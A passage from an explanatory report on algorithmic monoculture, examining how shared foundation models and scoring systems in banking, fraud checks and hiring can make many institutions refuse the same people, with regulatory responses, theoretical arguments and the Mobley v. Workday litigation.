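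On October 20, 2025, a cloud computing failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted online banking at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, along with services in many other industries. The banks' AI models did not cause the outage. Wraight quotes a warning from Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, that one failure at a provider with thousands of client firms can "reverberate across the financial system."

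Older technology has already led lenders to make shared wrong decisions, as when Equifax's faulty server sent wrong scores to many of them. For foundation models in banking, such decisions are still a projection. The European Central Bank published research in November 2026 on how AI could spread risks through the financial system. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that, according to this research, the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published eight days later, similarly warns that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together.

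These warnings are mostly about the stability of markets and banks. For example, an asset's price may collapse if many funds sell it at once because their models give similar results. A regulator concerned with financial stability has little reason to check whether every bank is refusing the same few honest customers, because those refusals don't put any bank in danger.

Regulators have little data even on the market version of the problem. The FSB surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Many authorities asked firms about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few collected data on correlations. Some assessed correlations together with supplier concentration. Supplier concentration is a rough substitute for correlation, because firms with different suppliers can still make the same mistakes, as the tests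 of language models showed.

### One base model under several brands

Counting suppliers can also miss sharing further down the supply chain. Two competing banks might buy fraud-checking tools from different companies that both adapted the same foundation model. Even researchers can struggle to detect this kind of sharing, as Kim and colleagues' comparison of the Google and Writer models showed.

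Open-weight models make the connection even harder to trace. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download, adapt and run a model without a contract. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported for the news site The Record that the investigation's three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

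Airbnb's customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, run on computers belonging to American service providers. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). According to the investigation, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a continuing contract with one. Someone who looked only at Airbnb's contracts might therefore find the American service providers but not Alibaba. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) first finding is that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track.

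The investigation has an openly political purpose. The chairmen want the United States to build cheap open models of its own, and they compare Chinese AI to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers later had to remove. In the headline of its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans made a similar appeal to the president.

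This gives the committees a reason to exaggerate how far the models have spread. Their account of the three companies is more reliable, because it draws on documents, briefings and written answers from the companies. But the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", so we can't tell from them how common such reuse is. None of the three companies is a bank, and the uses Smalley lists do not include deciding whom to lend to or hire.

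If an open-weight model has a fault, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change the copies that companies have already downloaded. Each company has to learn of the fault and replace or retrain its own copy. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can at least correct a mistake once for all its customers, as Equifax eventually did.

### Foundation models in decisions about people

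Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring and fraud detection, according to the European Central Bank. But "AI" in such statements includes purpose-built statistical models, which banks have used for years and which need not involve a foundation model. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that financial firms were cautiously adopting generative AI, which creates text and other content and usually relies on foundation models. It described the use of generative AI for critical functions as "apparently limited".

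Generative AI made up 56% of the systems in the 2026 British survey. Most of the growth seems to be in work that does not involve decisions about customers, since operations and IT accounted for about 31% of all systems and no other area accounted for more than 11%.

The survey also asked about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire gave these answers:

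| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% already |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% already |
| Act with human approval for certain steps | 22% already |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% already |
| Communicate with customers automatically | 16% already, 34% including plans for the next year |
| Execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes | At most 9% for each, including plans for the next year |

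The last row is the closest to a decision about an individual. If 9% of firms let agents approve customer outcomes, and those firms chose OpenAI as often as firms in the Cambridge survey did, only about one pair of firms in 200 would both use OpenAI's models and let agents make these decisions (0.58 × 0.09² = 0.5%). By comparison, 58% of pairs would both use OpenAI for something. But the calculation treats all firms alike, and two large banks could together handle a large share of a country's applicants.

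The 9% could also understate how much these models affect customers. An agent that supports a fraud investigator may in effect decide the case if the investigator nearly always accepts its recommendation. If a model summarizes an insurance claim and leaves out a key document, a human may reject the claim because of the omission. The figure also covers only agents, so it might exclude simpler systems that score claims.

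No public data show how many refusals of credit, accounts or insurance claims trace to one foundation model. To count them, firms would have to record the base model and version behind each decision, and someone would have to compare decisions about the same person across firms. Equifax could do something similar in 2022 because it had calculated all the scores itself. With foundation models, the developer may not know what a bank decided, and banks do not know their competitors' decisions.

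### What supervisors have done

British rules that took effect in January 2025 let regulators directly oversee "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, once the Treasury designates them. Wraight reports that the Treasury has designated four companies: the relevant Amazon, Google and Microsoft subsidiaries and Oracle's British arm. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Oversight was due to begin on July 13, 2026. It concerns the resilience of the companies' services, so it addresses outages but gives regulators no obvious way to check whether a model refuses the wrong people.

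The House of Commons Treasury Committee had wanted faster action. According to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*, it recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year and asked the FCA to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also recommended AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. In April 2026 the Bank's deputy governor replied that the Bank was not taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, 2026, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). According to a letter from the Bank reposted on regalert.today, a group of officials and industry representatives is studying concentration among model providers.

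Regulators could design a stress test to find people whom every lender wrongly refuses, which a test for market shocks would not do. They could ask 20 lenders to run the same several thousand invented applications through their live systems and report each decision and the base model behind it. If lenders with the same base model agreed much more often than lenders with similar policies but different models, the shared model would be a likely cause. Differences between applicants could not explain the gap, as they might in the Pymetrics data, because every lender would judge the same applications. To find errors, regulators would also need applications with a clear right answer, such as one containing a genuine document that a fraud check should accept.

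Better records would also help. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. These registers help trace outages, but they may omit an open-weight model that a bank downloads for free. The House committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running", a sensible aim whatever country a model comes from.

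International work has focused on monitoring and preparation. The FSB's 2025 report suggests indicators of how critical a supplier is and how easily firms could replace it. In June 2026 the FSB proposed non-binding "sound practices", including monitoring AI adoption and applying human-resources controls to agents as if they were "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to finance ministers that August about the risks of advanced AI (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that Bailey was mainly concerned about cyberattacks and called on firms to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or shared technology at the same time.

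### The industry's reply

techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argues that British finance does not need to own its technology to control it. Its November 2026 paper recommends more competition and a wider choice of suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). This would help more with outages than with shared mistakes. A bank that can switch suppliers quickly does not have to wait for the first to recover, but the new supplier may use the same base model, or a different one with many of the same faults.

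Financial firms seem to want more scrutiny of suppliers. They told the Bank of England that existing rules did not prevent safe adoption of AI, but asked for practical guidance and closer examination of outside models, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). In the 2026 survey, 40% rated the current risk from critical suppliers as high or severe, and 63% expected it to be high or severe within three years.

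Institutions have reason to ask for help, since only 24% reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build. For assurance, 81% relied on suppliers' statements and contracts. Regulators still hold each firm responsible for checking its suppliers. But even a bank that tested a model thoroughly on its own applicants could not tell whether its competitors were refusing the same people.

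## Whether a shared algorithm is worse than many different ones

Even if regulators could trace every refusal to the model behind it, they would still have to decide whether sharing a model does any harm. Lenders and employers turn some people down under any system, and a shared algorithm may be more accurate than the judgments it replaces. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether one shared algorithm (monoculture) is worse than many different ones (polyculture), and the answer depends largely on whether the number of opportunities is fixed.

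### When a bad rule becomes an unjust one

Suppose a hiring manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. The rule is silly and makes the firm miss good workers, but Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that it wrongs nobody. A rejected applicant who objected that the rule is arbitrary would have to claim that employers owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently, and employers have no such duty. An employer that rejects people because of their race does wrong them, but by violating a different duty, not by being arbitrary.

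Creel and Hellman think a hiring rule is harder to justify when many employers apply it. If the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data all happened to be bad employees, the model may reject every Williams graduate. This is a nuisance if one employer uses the model. If most employers in a field use it, Williams graduates can't work in that field, for a reason that doesn't even help the employers. Excluding people from so many jobs requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. An accurate rule can be justified by its benefit to the companies that use it, but that may not be enough.

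A false flag is worse than the shoelace rule even before it spreads. The manager who uses that rule only declines to hire someone, but whoever files a flag accuses a person to other institutions and has a duty to get it right. A false flag can therefore wrong a person even if only one bank acts on it.

### Two firms and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues against monoculture on grounds other than fairness to applicants. It proves that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, but the firms hire worse employees once they have all switched.

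A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. A would be worth 10 to either firm, B would be worth 1 and C nothing. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other firm then hires its favorite of the remaining two. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The only mistake a recruiter or the algorithm can make is to rank the candidates B, C, A. Each recruiter does this 20% of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm does it 10% of the time.

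If both firms use recruiters, A goes without a job only when both recruiters overlook A, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the algorithm, both miss A whenever it overlooks A, which happens 10% of the time. One of the firms always hires B, so the two hires together are worth on average 1 + 0.96 × 10 = 10.6 with recruiters and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 with the algorithm. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire, depending on what each firm uses.

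| | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Whatever its competitor does, a firm gets a better employee on average by using the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each averages 5.00 instead of the 5.30 it would get if both used their recruiters. A firm that switched back alone would do worse still, averaging 4.95. For the shared algorithm to beat two recruiters, it would have to overlook A less than 4% of the time, less than a fifth as often as either recruiter does.

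The example exaggerates the loss because A is worth much more than the others and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, the loss is about 4% with two firms and three candidates, and about 0.2% with three firms and four candidates. They also found cases where sharing makes no difference, and one where the second firm to hire does better by using the same ranking as the first. Their theorem shows that monoculture can lower the quality of hiring without any visible failure, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

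*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when many firms choose among many sources of advice, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one they reach by each pursuing its own interest. In the example above, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiter. A would then go without a job only 2% of the time, and the hires would be worth 10.8, or 8% more than when both firms use the algorithm.

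The proof starts with the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement. If, when firms choose selfishly, earlier firms have already taken at least half of these candidates' total value, the selfish outcome is worth at least half as much as the best one. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and each firm could expect to capture its share by switching to the source it would use in the best arrangement. If no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting at least that much.

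Hedden and Raghavan take this to mean that the option of sharing does only modest harm when firms are free to seek other advice. The limit itself is less reassuring, since firms could still lose half the possible value. It also depends on the assumption that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if sources can violate this assumption freely. The small losses in the worked examples are a better reason for optimism.

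*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also finds, reassuringly, that selfish firms do almost as well as firms coordinated by a central planner when there are many firms or each hires very few people. But the firms evaluate applicants in the same way in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure what they lose by sharing an algorithm.

### Why the same number of people go without a job

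In the example, one of the three candidates goes without a job whichever method the firms use. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show that in larger markets with a fixed number of jobs or college places, the number of people left out is also the same under either method. In their model, each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under monoculture, every firm uses the same score for an applicant. Under polyculture, each firm scores applicants separately, so an applicant needs a high enough score at only one firm to get a job. If firms kept the same cutoff under polyculture, too many people would score above it at one or more firms, so the firms have to raise it until the number of people they hire matches the number of jobs.

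This removes the large difference in the earlier example of ten institutions that each wrongly refused 10% of good applicants. In that example, independent judgment left almost nobody out, but only because the institutions had room for everyone they approved. Suppose instead that ten employers together have jobs for 90% of applicants, and that each judges independently and at random. Each would have to reject 79% of applicants, because 0.794^10 is about 10%. One applicant in ten would end up without a job, just as under a shared algorithm that rejects 10%.

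Monoculture can benefit successful applicants. Anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take the job they most want. Under polyculture, many people have to settle for whichever firm happened to rate them highly. Hedden and Raghavan add that people with several offers may be able to negotiate better pay.

The two arrangements do leave different people without jobs. With many firms, polyculture excludes almost only the weakest applicants, because a strong applicant is nearly certain to get a very high score from at least one firm. Under monoculture, one unlucky score can exclude a strong applicant from every firm. Peng and Garg proved this for scores that are rarely wildly wrong. They later proved that if wildly wrong scores are common enough, hiring under polyculture approaches a lottery as the number of firms grows.

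### Three candidates for two jobs

In response to the objection that monoculture shuts people out, Hedden and Raghavan point out that the number of jobs is fixed. Even if every firm uses the same ranking, the runner-up at one firm may get the job at the next.

They illustrate this with two firms and three candidates, A, B and C. Firm 1 hires first, and nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C goes without a job in the two that put C last, so the chance is one in three.

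If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings (6 × 6). C goes without a job in two kinds of case:

- Firm 1 ranks A first, which happens in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 ranks B above C, which happens in three of its six. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first, and Firm 2 ranks A above C. This gives another 6 pairs.

The chance is therefore 12/36, which is also one in three. This is much higher than the chance of C coming last in both rankings, because C can go without a job without coming last in either. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B.

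Hedden and Raghavan reason similarly about racial and other social groups. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one algorithm guarantees that a group gets nothing, while using several may not. If no algorithm is that biased, only using several can exclude a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings. They conclude that neither arrangement is clearly riskier.

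*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) describes another way sharing could harm a group. More correlation between rankings makes the outcome more efficient overall, but inequality may grow if the correlation is stronger for one group than for another, because people whose scores vary more from firm to firm have more separate chances of getting a high one. Correlation was unequal in practice for the two models that assessed skin lesions, which failed together more often than chance would predict on the darkest skin but not on the lightest.

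The three-candidate example rebuts the claim that monoculture leaves more people without jobs. But it treats every ranking as random, so no candidate deserves a job more than another. In the earlier example with two recruiters, A was clearly the best candidate, and sharing the algorithm raised A's chance of unemployment from 4% to 10%. Creel and Hellman object to exclusion without good reason, which became more common there even though the number of jobs stayed the same. Hedden and Raghavan discuss lost accuracy as a separate problem, but it also affects whether the people left out have a justified complaint. Their reply therefore works best when the shared algorithm is much more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

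They also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people unemployed year after year, because a good algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work. But that depends on how often a vendor updates its information, and Pymetrics could reuse an applicant's game results for 330 days.

Creel has argued elsewhere that the number of applicants who reach a human recruiter matters. Under polyculture, different firms screen out different people, so more applicants reach a recruiter at some firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this brings little benefit unless it changes who gets hired. They compare hiring to sports, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. The same reply applies to the Pymetrics study, in which Bommasani and colleagues measured rejections only at the screening stage.

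### Mistakes that nobody discovers

Hedden and Raghavan accept that polyculture has an advantage in the information it produces. They think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that a shared system may never receive evidence that it was wrong about someone. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may rank it lower, and later recruiters may never see it.

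Hedden and Raghavan tested this with a simulation in which 1,000 people choose one after another between two options, such as two restaurants, without knowing which is better. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, a few bad early results can make them all abandon the better option. If people belong to several groups with separate records, at least one group is likely to keep trying it. They also prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better if everyone shares one record.

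Hiring reduces this loss of information because two firms can't hire the same person, so most have to try candidates further down the list. In a second simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture still did better than an equally accurate monoculture. But real platforms deliberately show some lower-ranked results to learn more about them, and people with unusual tastes also provide information when they ignore recommendations. Hedden and Raghavan therefore consider the lost information a real but not decisive disadvantage of monoculture.

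### When refusing one person admits nobody else

Hedden and Raghavan concede that their reply about the number of jobs would fail if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, because more people would then get jobs under polyculture. They set this case aside because they see no reason to expect polyculture to create jobs.

Neither they nor Peng and Garg discuss fraud flags, but their reasoning suggests that bank accounts belong with the exception. A bank doesn't have a fixed number of current accounts to hand out, so if it refuses someone because of a false fraud flag, it doesn't accept someone else instead. Each false flag that every bank acts on therefore adds to the number of people without an account.

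Lending is a mixed case. Hedden and Raghavan group it with hiring because lenders have a limited amount of money to lend, so a loan refused to one borrower may go to another. This is plausible over a year. But a lender that refuses everyone with a score below 660 uses a fixed threshold, at least until it changes its policy, and Equifax's server fault lasted only three weeks.

Independent checks would also let in more fraudsters. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are fraudsters. Each check wrongly refuses 1% of honest applicants and catches 90% of fraudsters, and everyone tries up to three banks. The table compares three arrangements. In the third, each bank independently reviews flagged applicants, and a review clears half of the honest people and mistakenly clears 5% of the fraudsters.

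| Arrangement | Honest people whom all three banks refuse | Fraudsters who get an account |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank checks independently | Fewer than 1 | 271 |
| All banks obey one shared flag | 990 | 100 |
| All banks see the flag but review it independently | 124 | 228 |

These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Obeying the shared flag keeps out 171 more fraudsters than independent checks do, but it also shuts out about 990 honest people. Greater accuracy would not easily close that gap, because the shared check would have to be wrong about only one honest applicant in a million to exclude as few honest people as three independent checks do. On the other hand, one fraudster with a bank account may steal from many people, so 171 fraudsters could do more harm than the false flags.

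The table also overstates how many fraudsters independent checks would catch. TSB suspected Ms D because of one payment into her TSB account. Without a shared database, other banks would not have known about the payment and could not have repeated TSB's mistake. But they also would not have known about real frauds at TSB, and might have caught far fewer than 90% of the people who committed them.

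Fraudsters can also apply more often than honest people. In Peng and Garg's model, submitting more applications improves a person's chances under polyculture but not under monoculture. Peng and Garg worry that polyculture therefore favors wealthier students, because American applicants who used the Common App to apply to 15 or more colleges in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. In banking, polyculture would favor people who open accounts for criminal purposes. A fraudster who tries ten independent banks instead of three is more than twice as likely to get an account. An honest person with a job and one address is unlikely to make ten applications.

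The problem of undiscovered mistakes is probably worse in banking than in hiring. If a firm's favorite candidate takes another job, the firm must try someone else, and may learn that it had underrated that person. A bank has no similar need to accept an applicant with a marker. If every bank refuses the applicant, none of them finds out how that person would have used the account.

### Randomizing close decisions

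Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to shared systems to make them less uniform. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model identifies nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another identifies nine but misses Alice. The two models are equally accurate, so an employer has no reason to prefer either, but if every employer uses the first one, every employer will reject Juan.

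Their solution is to keep all the models that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose ten such models each miss a different qualified applicant. If two firms both use the same model, the applicant it misses has no chance at either. If each firm instead picks a model at random for each applicant, each of these ten applicants has a 10% chance of being missed at one firm but only a 1% chance of being missed at both. The employers lose no accuracy on average.

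With a fixed number of jobs, using different models can't reduce the number of people left out, but it can stop the same person from being rejected every time. It can't help someone whom all the models miss.

Jain, Creel and Wilson's *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) bases a similar proposal on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome thinks that people with unequal claims to something should often have unequal chances of getting it, rather than it always going to the person with the strongest claim. Hedden and Raghavan reply that even if this is right, a lottery may be less fair than no lottery. Suppose one candidate should have a 90% chance of getting a job and another 10%. Giving the job to the first candidate comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin. But if the fair chances were 52% and 48%, the coin toss would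 come much closer. The objection therefore leaves room for randomizing between people whom the available evidence can't reliably separate, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) recommends.

To apply the idea to fraud flags, banks could choose some flagged applicants at random and investigate them thoroughly before deciding. This would give those applicants a fair hearing and help show how many flags are false. Banks should not ignore flags at random, because a known fraudster could keep applying until a bank ignored the flag.

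### Combining several judgments

Hedden and Raghavan suggest building a shared algorithm by combining many models into an ensemble, so that firms share a ranking without losing the information that separate models would provide. In the example with two recruiters, an algorithm that overlooked A only when both recruiters did would be wrong 4% of the time. If the firms shared it, they would do as well as with separate recruiters.

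To test the idea, they simulated a market with 1,000 candidates. Each firm had its own imperfect estimate of every candidate's value, and the ensemble used the average of all these estimates. The ensemble chose the best employees, separate firms did almost as well, and firms sharing a single estimate did worst. Each decision by a separate firm uses only a small part of the information that the ensemble combines from all the firms.

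The simulation assumes that the firms' errors are independent and that their estimates can be combined without expense or effort. An ensemble of ten copies of one language model would gain little, because the copies share so many mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that ensembles are always practical. An algorithm that first needed an opinion from every firm's hiring manager would not save any work.

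Fraud databases have a similar problem, because one marker may repeat the suspicion behind another, as in Mr G's case. Anyone who combines markers needs to know where each came from. Even with a good ensemble, honest applicants who were wrongly flagged would be refused at every bank.

### Keeping other routes open

Jain and colleagues analyze the problem using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of bottlenecks, narrow points that people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it bars people outright instead of being one consideration among several. They argue that severe bottlenecks need attention even when there is a good reason for them.

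Adding algorithms does not always make a bottleneck less severe. Jain and colleagues imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm decides who gets a good life. Each year it chooses 99% of people and leaves out a different 1%, so many kinds of people get many chances even though there is only one decision-maker and one test. Conversely, a hundred vendors whose models all reject the same people would be little better than one. Jain and colleagues conclude that variety among models, criteria and employers is valuable only if it opens opportunities to more kinds of people.

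This weakens the case for one of Creel and Hellman's proposals, a ban on any one company's algorithm dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. They acknowledge the ban may not be enough, because competing developers often train their models on the same data. The tests of language models from different companies support that doubt.

By this standard, a fraud marker is a severe bottleneck for the person it names. Many kinds of institution consult the database, and the marker can last for six years, so it keeps excluding the same person rather than a different one each year. Banks could make the bottleneck less severe without ignoring the marker, for example by offering flagged applicants accounts with low limits on incoming and outgoing payments. That would let an honest person receive wages and pay bills while greatly reducing how much money a fraudster could move.

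### Repairing one system instead of many

A shared system can also make bias easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring outcomes depend directly on one ranking under monoculture, while under polyculture they depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire, so it's harder to tell what caused a disparity. The Pymetrics study supports this, because the researchers could use one company's records to look for racial disparities at 156 employers. A shared system can also make errors easier to fix, as when Equifax stopped its error for every lender by repairing one server.

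But Pymetrics' own pooled analysis showed that having all the data in one place doesn't ensure that anyone examines it properly. No employer can see all of its competitors' decisions, so Jain and colleagues want the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, to collect information on rejected candidates from many employers. The agency could then look for people whom all of them reject, such as those who stopped work to care for a child.

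Central control also lets a bad change reach everyone at once, as Equifax's test code did. A supplier can reduce this risk by running the old and new versions side by side and investigating large differences before switching. Even a successful repair affects only later decisions. The law determines whether people who were already refused can make a supplier or lender reopen their cases.

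## Challenging a score that comes from a shared supplier

To obtain redress, someone refused by several deployers of the same model must learn that a model played a part, identify it and its supplier, see what information it used and why it gave that result, get the error corrected, and get the correction to every deployer. People with false flags often get stuck at these steps too, but somebody can delete a flag, whereas there is no entry to delete when the fault lies in patterns the model learned from its training data.

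| Step | False flag in a shared database | Fault in a model's learned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that it played a part | US users must send a notice after a refusal; UK filers need not warn anyone | Applicants often don't know that an employer uses AI |
| Identifying the source | The person's file names the filer | Several companies may have built parts of the tool |
| Seeing the input and reason | The person can read the entry | Every input may be correct, and the reason may be hard to state |
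| Correcting the error | The filer changes or deletes the entry | The supplier has to retrain or replace the model |
| Reaching every deployer | Later searches show the correction, though copies and old decisions remain | Each deployer has to adopt the new version and reopen old decisions |

Suppose 20 employers use a model that has learned to give low scores to people who stopped work to care for a child. One such applicant's resume correctly shows a three-year gap. If one employer reconsiders and interviews her, the other 19 still see a low score, and other parents with similar gaps still get low scores everywhere. She could raise her score by hiding the gap, but that would make her resume less accurate. The supplier can retrain the model, but the new version may misjudge other people instead, as Amazon's updated system replaced old mistakes with new ones.

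It may also be unclear what the right score was. *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 test of two recruitment platforms by the campaign group Privacy International, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. An applicant who persuaded such a platform to score them again might do better by luck, while any underlying fault remained.

### Suing the supplier instead of the employers

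Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose hiring software many employers use. Every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. If he had sued each employer separately, he would have had only one rejection to show in each case, so in 2023 he sued Workday.

Workday argued that federal job discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) agreed that Workday was not an employment agency. But the laws also cover an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be one if employers had let its software do part of their hiring, such as rejecting candidates. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could escape the law by handing the work to somebody else. She said the maker of a spreadsheet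 program, by contrast, is not responsible when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the employer chose the rule.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let Mobley argue disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately shuts out a protected group, whatever its purpose. The case can therefore help only some of the people whom a shared model misjudges. The Williams College graduates in Creel and Hellman's example could not bring this kind of claim unless the rule also disproportionately affected a protected group.

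In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go ahead for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had objected that employers choose which AI features to turn on, and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday also warned that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not think the size of the alleged harm was a reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

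The order also makes it easier to seek a change to the software than to seek money. Applicants who want a court to stop Workday's alleged discrimination need to show only that it made them compete on unequal terms and that they plan to apply again. They don't have to prove that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could matter if they seek damages. An applicant rejected by 50 employers can therefore ask the court to stop the discrimination without arguing over who else applied for each job.

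Lin ruled in June 2026 that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its California headquarters. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also let stand a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their work history. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal early over the age claims. She has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

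### Records that nobody has to hand over

To prove disparate impact, the applicants need to know who applied, how the software scored them and what happened next. In her 2025 order, Lin thought Workday could probably supply enough data to notify people, because its contracts allow disclosure under a court order. A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because she found that the disclosure clause did not give Workday a right to obtain the data whenever it wanted. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, some of the third parties the applicants had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday.

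Because the data sits on Workday's servers, Lin asked for a fresh look at whether Workday possessed it. The answer in July 2026 was no, because Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening its customers' password-protected accounts (Strydom (2026), *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, a consultancy's article). CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, warns that employers may have to produce the data themselves. The applicants may therefore have to collect the data from hundreds of employers, even though one supplier stores it. Equifax, by contrast, could identify the people with wrong scores from its own records.

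Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it runs such tests, but she held that mentioning them did not oblige it to disclose them. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to run their testing through lawyers so that they can withhold the results too. If they do, an applicant may read that a tool has passed its supplier's checks but be unable to see what the checks found.

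On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider groups for race, sex, age and disability. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says applicants' statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If someone spread 100 applications evenly across those employers, about 18 would have gone to employers that used the AI.

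That figure seriously weakens the argument that many rejections mean an algorithm was responsible, but it doesn't show that the AI had no effect. Because most job applications end in rejection or silence, it is more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants succeed at each kind of employer. The applicants' expert did not analyze age because the data they had obtained did not include it.

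Workday also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. If so, two employers that use Workday may not use the same calculation, and an applicant has no easy way to find out whether they do. Mobley's complaint alleged that the software integrated "pymetrics", and Workday replied that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

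### Whether a candidate score is a consumer report

In another lawsuit, job applicants are claiming the rights that people have over their credit files. Erin Kistler has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. In December 2025, she applied for jobs at PayPal through a web address that contained the name of Eightfold AI, a company that ranks job applicants. She got no interview. In January 2026, she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California.

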